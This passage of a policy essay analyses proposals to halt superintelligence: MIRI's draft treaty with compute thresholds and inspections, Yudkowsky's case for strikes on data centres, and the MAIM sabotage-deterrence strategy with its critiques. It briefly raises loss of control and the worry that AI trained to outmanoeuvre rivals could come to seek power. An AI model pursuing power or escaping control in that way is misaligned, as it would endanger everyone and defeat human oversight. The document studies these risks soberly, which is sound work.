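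Campaigners who ask for slower AI development might instead see the same officials bar foreign researchers, favour a friendlier company or demand the removal of a model's limits on military use. Officials can also reverse themselves within weeks. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and says it undermines global efforts to make AI safe. Some European lawmakers took the shutdown as proof that the European Union needs its own AI. If they succeed, an order meant to contain a dangerous model will have helped to start new frontier projects outside US control.

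Campaigners could reduce these dangers by asking for a law instead of a favour. A law with published thresholds, independent tests and a right of appeal would make it harder for officials to pick a target for political reasons. The Center for American Progress names two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. But a law would take much longer to obtain than a letter, and the executive has little reason to want one. When asked in July about making more rules, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

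## The proposed international ban on superintelligence and its enforcement

Congress could stop every frontier project in the United States, but foreign ones would continue. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty intended to stop all of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting progress toward superintelligence until somebody can build it safely. The researchers think this could take decades. People could keep using existing AI models in the meantime.

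### Why stopping one company or country is not enough

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) makes a similar argument about companies. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI altogether, other companies would hire its researchers and buy the chips. Yudkowsky concludes that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. OpenAI staff threatened to move to Microsoft in 2023, which is good evidence that researchers would change companies. But the conclusion about the 5% leaves out what people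 might do with the extra time, as Katja Grace pointed out in a reply to him in 2022.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares advise governments to reject any plan that fails if Sam Altman refuses, and to consult experts on chips and monitoring instead of the heads of AI companies. This advice appears in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

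### What the signatories would give up

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The United States and China would both have to agree to every new measure, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. Any other country could join the treaty. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, could accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear plants.

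The main limits apply to training, which the treaty measures in floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a chip performs.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
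| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

These limits are very low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, which was near the frontier in 2025. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, could reach the upper limit in under three hours. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

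Within 120 days, each member country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster that size would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them, but inspectors would be on site constantly. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory, and countries outside the treaty generally couldn't buy any, which would give them a reason to join.

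Governments would also have to stop research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, that lets developers spread training over many small sites, or that improves AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, could continue.

If someone reported a suspicious site, the Council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Informants and their families could claim asylum abroad.

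### From sanctions to force

If a state refused to comply, the treaty's members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, a member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI hardware. The member would have to keep its action necessary and proportionate and explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. It could not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. A member could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters first and could still face force afterwards.

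Scher and colleagues justify the use of force as self-defence, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They also think the threat of force must be explicit to deter leaders who wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them. Writing the power down also lets the drafters limit it.

The legal argument for a strike is weak as it stands. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it permits force before an attack. A country training a large model has not attacked anybody, and its leaders may sincerely think the model is safe. The treaty's members could promise not to retaliate against each other for a justified strike, but that promise would not bind a country that never signed.

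The draft cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but acknowledges that precedents show only that states can take such measures, not that the measures work. It proposes an agreed ban backed by the threat of force, whereas advocates of MAIM would have states deter each other by threatening sabotage.

### Yudkowsky's argument for air strikes

Yudkowsky (2023) had proposed much of this in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time* that March. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt instead of a six-month pause, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large clusters, track every AI chip sold and keep lowering the limit on training as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, member states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He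 also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the nuclear war his own plan might cause. Whether a strike on a data centre is justified depends on how dangerous the data centre is. If a strike carried a 5% chance of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people, it would cause 50 million deaths on average. It would still save lives on average, counting only the 8 billion people now alive, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks the chance of extinction is far higher, while someone who considers superintelligence distant or controllable would put it lower for any one data centre.

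After an attack on Altman's home in April 2026, Yudkowsky distinguished the force he proposed from private violence. He argued that lawful force comes from a few known sources, and that people can predict and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes, for example, knows that the state will not shoot them for tax evasion. Private violence gives people no such assurance, and it cannot stop AI because attacking one person or company leaves the others to continue.

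He applied the same reasoning to North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear weapons. If North Korea built an illegal data centre, he said, the great powers should state plainly that they are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. He thinks a vague warning would be more dangerous than an explicit one, and cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's polite warnings as conciliatory.

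A reader replied that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but that states do not always punish predictably. The June order against Anthropic's models supports this point because it came without public notice. The draft treaty's published limits would make force more predictable, although its members could skip sanctions and attack immediately in an emergency.

### Hidden data centres

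A ban works only if each country can tell whether the others are obeying it. Large data centres are easy to find because of their size and electricity demand, but small ones are not.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the 10^24 limit | How hard it is to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
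| 100 | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

Someone could therefore use a cluster of 1,000 chips to break the rules in less than two weeks, and nobody knows whether inspectors would find the cluster. Scher and colleagues also think smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

They reply that a secret project would have to escape several kinds of search at once. Inspectors could compare sales records with declared chips, and intelligence agencies could use satellite images and interview technicians. Any large project would also employ people who might report it because they fear superintelligence. The low limit also provides some protection, because a model trained with 10^24 operations is probably not dangerous, and a run 100 times larger would take 1,000 chips more than three years.

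The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the 1975 treaty against such weapons. The comparison is imperfect because that treaty had no inspection system. The draft ban on superintelligence does allow inspections, but inspecting a suspicious site needs the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites, which the draft would forbid the blocking country to obstruct.

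### Better algorithms and the people who invent them

A limit on computing becomes less useful as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. A single invention can also reduce the number suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by an estimated factor of 7.2.

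The treaty would restrict research because governments might otherwise eventually have to monitor home computers. The proposal describes such restrictions as "normally a bad idea". The head of the technical body could lower the training limit immediately if there was a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Monitoring researchers may be feasible because there are few of them. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000, of whom a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. American and Chinese officials could interview them and keep track of their jobs. After the Cold War, an international centre reduced the spread of nuclear weapons by giving Soviet scientists peaceful work, and AI researchers might need similar help. However, the draft acknowledges that a few people working on an entirely different kind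 of AI with ordinary computers would be hard to detect. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would also face a difficult free-speech challenge.

A newer difficulty is that AI can now do some of this research. In August 2025 the drafters thought that running existing models would not contribute much to building a superintelligence, so they concentrated on training. They warned that if a model could automate AI research, governments would also need to control how people used it, which would be more intrusive. Anthropic's technology has since passed a threshold for precautions against recursive self-improvement, so a treaty that let companies run such models without checking what they were working on might no longer be enough.

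### Who controls the enforcers

The powers in the draft would be useful to a repressive government. Officials would know where the chips were and what AI researchers were doing, and they could deny people access to AI. Scher and colleagues accept this risk, though they suggest defining the powers narrowly and sharing control among several countries. They consider the alternative worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

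Yudkowsky points out that people in the 1940s and 1950s also thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons. Inspectors later helped slow the spread of those weapons without controlling anyone's daily life. This precedent is reassuring for most people, who will never own a data centre, but less so for AI researchers, who would work under permanent supervision.

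Smaller countries would also have reason to worry. The Council would review each use of force, but since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block any finding against itself. The two could also amend the treaty without the other members' consent. The drafters argue that this arrangement reflects who has power over AI and lets the Council act quickly. Both points are true, but neither would reassure a country that the United States or China had bombed.

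### When a moratorium pays

The proposal depends on the United States and China wanting a ban. Scher and colleagues concede that neither was worried enough in 2025 to want one, but expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. Critics reply that each country would still gain by racing, whatever the other did.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled a game in which that is not always true. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs both states *C*. A *C* of 2 means a loss twice as large as the value of winning safely.

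The main condition is that *C* must be high enough. If the other state pauses, a state does best to pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*))(1 − *p*) − 1.

Here *r* is the 15% risk, *p* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *σ* measures uncertainty about whether and by whom superintelligence can be built. A second formula gives the higher value of *C* at which a state should pause even if its rival races. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these results:

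| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least | Pausing is best even against a racing rival if *C* is at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps some benefit, little uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two values in each row, both states prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each will race if it expects the other to. In that range, inspections could prevent a race by giving each state reason to trust the other.

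A large lead makes agreement harder. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states race, under the assumptions in the first row. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause whatever its rival does, while the rival does best to race. An American government that became frightened before China's did could find itself in the leader's position.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they simplify by assuming only two states, each of which acts rationally as a single player and chooses once. The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. If it were 5%, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

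In the model, a pause is also much milder than the draft treaty. A state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win, more slowly but with no risk. Under the treaty, nobody could build it, perhaps for decades. Suppose keeping such a ban is worth 0.5 to each state, and a state that breaks it is certain to finish first. Breaking it is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* on average, so the ban is stable only if *C* is at least 2.3. That is still a modest number for a catastrophe that could include extinction, but leaders would have to believe the 15% risk.

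Roussel and colleagues think leaders are becoming more worried about AI, and cite expert warnings, American polls, the 2023 summit in Britain and new government safety institutes. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. This evidence is stronger for the West than for China. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

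### Where governments stand

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, world leaders called for stronger AI safeguards while Trump promoted what he calls "Super Intelligence" (Euronews, *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). In a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wrote that the situation required practical solutions. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three civil-society groups urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. The campaigner Andrea Miotti wanted superintelligence banned outright, and argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should not wait for another warning.

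Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most direct American proposal that week. His bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The Trump administration has shown no sign of wanting a ban. An American ban would also face the problem the treaty's drafters describe, unless it put pressure on other countries. Yudkowsky recounts that when the sponsors of a proposed national halt to new data centres asked his opinion, he told them a superintelligence abroad could kill Americans just as easily. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

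Scher and colleagues expected a treaty to come in stages, starting with joint declarations and direct communication between American and Chinese officials. The hotline that the two governments arranged in 2026 is one such step, but it does not limit anyone's AI training. Negotiations over autonomous weapons, a narrower danger, have gone slowly. UN-backed talks ended on 21 November with a softened agreement to continue them for two more years, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

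The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, one of the draft's models, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year for that long, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need about 5 × 10^21. That is below the draft treaty's lowest threshold for monitoring.

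## The proposal that states deter each other by threatening sabotage

A treaty could take longer to negotiate than superintelligence takes to build. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, described a way for states to restrain each other without waiting for one. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that a state will threaten to sabotage a rival's project if it seems close to superintelligence, and that such threats could stop both sides from racing. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age.

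### From fear of a rival to restraint

The argument starts from what a state would lose if a rival built superintelligence first. The only state with superintelligence could invent weapons faster than others could copy them, and might learn to disable a rival's nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, that no promise of peaceful use would reassure Russia about an American superintelligence. If the leading state lost control of its system, everyone would be in danger, including its allies.

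A small lead could become decisive through what Hendrycks calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Sam Altman has talked of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

The next premise is that sabotage would be easy. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars of equipment in buildings that are hard to hide, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most of the companies building it as "remarkably lax". Better protection would take time and money away from research, so a project in a hurry will probably stay vulnerable. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare ways to disrupt their technology, so they would need little persuading to sabotage an AI project.

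If both premises hold, a government that races should expect its rivals to sabotage its project before it is finished. It would fund the project and probably get nothing, which makes an agreement to go slowly more attractive. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that the United States might threaten Chinese data centres, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might make similar threats against an American project. Russia has little chance of winning the race, so it would give up little by accepting a general slowdown. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state in Russia's position might start a war if it could neither disrupt a rival's project nor steal the result.

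The threats would form an escalation ladder. A state would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that starting low also lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough.

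Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend ways to keep the arrangement stable. States would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, build data centres far from cities, and develop ways to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots for customers.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM invites a comparison with MAD, which critics have used against the proposal. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They judged that MAIM lacks four of them, including a clear trigger and good visibility, and that it is doubtful whether MAIM has the other three.

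| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What each side can see | Missiles on their way, in time to respond | Large data centres, but not reliably what the AI inside them can do |
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems likely to give a rival dominance |
| When the response comes | After the feared act | Before it |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country, almost certainly | Delays or ruins an AI project, if it works |

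Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong tests. Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation, so a state has to know who attacked it and still be able to strike back. Under MAIM, states threaten preemption instead, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A sabotaged project fails whether or not its owners know who did it. They also expect less of MAIM than of MAD, since it would only have to prevent a dangerous race for some years, until states could move to something easier to verify.

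That reply deals well with the objections about retaliation, but it makes visibility more important, because a state under MAIM has to act on a judgement about something that hasn't happened yet, while a nuclear power can wait until it detects an attack. Anonymous sabotage also fits badly with the argument that early, mild attacks show a rival where the limits are, since a government can't learn another state's limits without knowing which state carried out the attack.

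### When seven alarms in ten are false

A made-up example shows how heavily the proposal depends on observability, meaning how well one state can tell what another's AI projects have achieved. Suppose that of 1,000 suspected projects, 50 are real bids for superintelligence and the rest are harmless. If a state's intelligence agencies flag 80% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless projects, they raise 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of their alarms are true.

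The state puts its loss at 100 if a real project succeeds and at 20 if it strikes, including possible retaliation. If strikes always work, it should strike whenever the chance that a project is real exceeds 20%. Seven in ten alarms are false, but an alarm still means a 30% chance that the project is real, so the state strikes every time. Its leaders needn't be reckless to do this, because ignoring an alarm would lead to an average loss of 30, more than the 20 from striking. Ten real projects raise no alarm and go ahead.

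| Change to the example | Chance that the alarm is true | Chance needed to justify a strike | Does the state strike? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 20% | Yes |
| Strikes work only half the time | 30% | 40% | No |
| A strike costs 40 instead of 20 | 30% | 40% | No |
| Agencies wrongly flag 5% instead of 10% | 46% | 20% | Yes |
| A second, equally good and independent check agrees | 77% | 20% | Yes |
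| The state puts its loss at 1,000 | 30% | 2% | Yes |

Requiring a second check would prevent nine in ten of the mistaken strikes but miss eight more real projects. The last row is more worrying because a state that fears for its survival needs only a 2% chance that a project is real to justify a strike, and a suspected project has a 5% chance before anyone investigates it. Such a state would attack every project it suspected unless its agencies could show that the chance was below 2%.

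Real warnings might be no better than these. Jason Ross Arnold notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that agencies can count chips and data centres, but that a new algorithm may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that needed far less money and equipment than its American competitors. Arnold also thinks that progress could come too fast for a second check, and that a dozen or more laboratories are hard to watch at once. Watching rivals could itself cause a crisis, because spying to measure their progress looks much like spying to steal their methods. Each side might also spread false information to seem less advanced.

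He fears a spiral in which each state expects the other to attack on suspicion and decides to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information could lead to war, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to add inspections and other verification, which would serve as the second check in the example.

They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but it could make a mistake more harmful. A state that misreads a rival's data centre might sabotage it, when it might otherwise have spent more on its own AI. Getting the inspections may also be difficult. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states demand them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state would have to threaten other targets instead, and he expects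 the other side to resist that as blackmail.

### Where to draw the line

A company can hand a little more of its research to AI every month, without any single event as unmistakable as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, because no single step seems to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that progress is general, so a model that writes better commercial software is probably also better at AI research. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, when even developers cannot predict exactly how capable a new model will be, and its abilities can grow after training as people find better ways to use it.

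Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a usable line, which a state crosses when a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation by itself. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. A later article, Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody knows exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that NATO never would.

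In both examples the deterred state can easily stay far from the line. AI companies move toward theirs through ordinary business, because each step toward automated research is useful to them. The 2026 warnings that automated AI research might be close did not describe the full autonomy Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind, but a rival that waits for full autonomy may have little time to respond. Abecassis cites fears that the final stage could pass too quickly for anyone to react, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it lasting months or years.

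Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Outsiders can observe both, so a state enforcing the limit would not have to guess what a model could do. Such a limit would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. His proposal is close to the draft ban that MIRI published seven months later.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

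Deterrence theorists distinguish denial, which convinces an opponent that an act will fail, from punishment, which makes the opponent regret it even if it succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, and Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do much more than delay a rival. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises he describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly.

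The threat of delay may not be enough to deter a state from racing. Suppose that a state values finishing first at 100 and spends 10 on racing. If sabotage ruins the project with probability *q*, the expected value of racing is 100(1 − *q*) − 10, so sabotage must succeed more than 90% of the time to make racing not worthwhile. If finishing first is worth 1,000, the figure is 99%. If each successful attack also did the racing state other damage worth 50, a success rate above 60% would be enough in the original case. States may therefore be tempted to move from denial, which only stops the project, to punishment, which adds other damage. Abecassis considers punishment far more likely to end in uncontrolled escalation.

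Three researchers at the think tank RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made the simpler objection that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well defy the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused all talks, its rivals would learn how hostile it was. These are good reasons to expect a slower race, but they no longer depend on deterring anyone from racing.

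Sabotage may also become less effective over time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that deterrence can slow AI but probably cannot halt it permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving and developers would learn to spread training over many sites. If algorithms improve threefold each year, as the treaty's drafters assumed, training that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years. This does not refute MAIM's defenders, who expect it to last only some years, but it limits the time they have to arrange a replacement.

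A project could also protect itself from sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect well-funded national projects to become much harder to hack or infiltrate, partly because AI would find and fix their security flaws. Rivals might then be able to threaten only missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja say that hardening a project this much would take a long time and put the project at a disadvantage in the race. They also want states to avoid protections that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

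Delaney says that advice could mean a government favouring MAIM should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity for its AI projects. That conflicts with other safety advice. Dario Amodei delayed Anthropic's next training run partly to protect the model's weights from theft, and it is hard to see how a company could leave its systems open to a rival state's agencies without also making the weights easier for criminals to steal.

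### The risk of war

An attack on an AI project could provoke a much larger response. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for nuclear retaliation against a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. In the example above, doubling the cost of a strike to 40 stops the state from acting on any single alarm, true or false. A threat of retaliation can therefore prevent mistaken attacks, but it also makes the threat of sabotage less believable.

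The opposite failure is an attack the target does not expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A leader who regards a training run as ordinary business would see an attack on it as unprovoked. They also imagine a state firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced model there.

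Hendrycks and Khoja think that a bid for total dominance is itself an act of aggression and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They answer the objection that nobody sees AI training that way by saying that norms change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about what governments will come to accept, but sabotage faces the same legal difficulty as the treaty's strikes.

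They argue more convincingly that the alternative is also dangerous. If states are going to fear each other's AI projects anyway, discussing limits and starting with mild measures is safer than improvising in a panic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this. They think an unrestrained race would also make nuclear war more likely, but cannot say which risk is greater.

They are just as unsure about the effect on alignment. Deterrence would give researchers more time to learn how to control advanced AI. But governments would probably want AI systems that could police and outmanoeuvre a powerful rival, and training systems for that purpose could encourage them to seek power.

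### What states will do and what they should do

*Superintelligence Strategy* both predicts that states will sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence and recommends that they preserve their ability to do so. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell which claim the paper was making. A defender of the paper conceded in a comment under their article that this "could have been clearer".

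Delaney later separated the two claims. He assumes that the United States leads and divides the prediction into three steps, each depending on the ones before it.

| Step | Delaney's estimate | A reason to doubt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | Some of China's nuclear weapons might survive anything an early superintelligence could do |
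| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying or stealing |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% | Politicians may treat backing down as weakness, or think that China is bluffing |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%. The result would be 39% if each were ten points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower. Delaney thinks that even if all three steps happened, the arrangement would last only if each side could verify that the other was not secretly racing.

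Whether states *should* behave this way depends on other factors, including three that Delaney names: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely alignment is to be solved with and without extra time, and how valuable a future that the United States shares with China would be. Leaving the last aside, suppose that MAIM brings a 10% chance of a nuclear war half as bad as losing control of superintelligence. Someone who thinks the extra time would raise the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 70% should support MAIM, because the expected harm falls from 0.50 to 0.32, where 1 is the harm from a complete loss of control. They should oppose it if they think the chance would rise only from 90% to 92%, because the expected harm then grows from 0.10 to about 0.12.

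A supporter of the proposal would advise Washington to build data centres in remote places and leave them open to a rival's inspection and attack, while an opponent would advise it to fortify them and threaten severe retaliation. Delaney thinks both should want better ways to verify an agreement and more research on alignment.

A state that fears only a rival's superintelligence, rather than superintelligence in general, could steal the leading model instead of wrecking it, and would then have less reason to sabotage anything. It could also sabotage its rival and continue its own project. The frontier would then move to a different country, after a delay as long as the rival's lead. Delaney expects that sabotaging a rival while continuing to build would provoke the United States, and thinks that if China were alarmed enough to attack, it would probably also offer to slow its own project.

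### The idea in Washington in 2026

Neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM, which is a problem because the strategy depends on each side knowing what the other will not tolerate. Their silence is also mild evidence against the prediction, since AI companies now believe they are close to the recursive self-improvement that was supposed to alarm rival states. But covert sabotage could be happening without the public knowing, and governments may not believe the companies.

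The closest thing to an official plan is advice from a think tank, the Center for New American Security. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends an exercise in which officials would work out what might lead Washington to act against a Chinese AGI project, and how. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, was a national security official under President Obama. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that Stokes discussed physical sabotage and cyberattacks as options for whichever state was behind in AGI development, and thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

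Some coverage made the recommendation sound more warlike than it was. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an OECD entry in a database of AI incidents, presents an exercise about intervention as a proposal for strikes in its headline. The entry adds that the recommendation was "widely criticized as reckless", but an AI system wrote that text, which does not represent the OECD's views.

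Stokes's own analysis gives reasons for caution about MAIM. He thinks a country with AGI would not automatically dominate the world, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military strength. He also warns that AGI may arrive gradually and that outsiders may be unable to observe it. He thinks China's AI community is less focused on AGI than Silicon Valley is. If he is right, Beijing may fear an American project less than the theory requires. Stokes recommends better tracking of the inputs to AGI. He also recommends talks with China, which became more likely after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in May 2026, and wants the United States to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first.

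Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, reassurance and greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries develop. They say their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI, so it would protect a country against a rival's AI without slowing anyone's frontier project.

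## What past attacks on weapons programmes and data centres achieved

As far as the public knows, no state has attacked a rival's frontier AI project to stop it, so the evidence on whether the sabotage MAIM relies on would work is indirect. Most of it comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, where the attackers wanted to delay a dangerous technology. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026 hit the kind of building that such sabotage might target, but for a different purpose.

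*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks achieved less, often because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The attacks that worked came long before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when international law gives an attacker the least support. A state that attacked an AI project that early would be acting before anybody could show that the project was dangerous.

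### Israel's raid on Osirak

Osirak was a research reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, Israel tried diplomacy, a press campaign, sabotage and the assassination of three scientists, but none of these stopped the project. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor before it started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to an article by Jeffrey Fields, a professor of international relations, republished by FlaglerLive.

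Two years later the CIA reported in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the bombs had destroyed the reactor's containment vessel and control room, but that many components below ground had suffered little or no damage. The agency thought France could rebuild Osirak in one to three years, but France decided not to.

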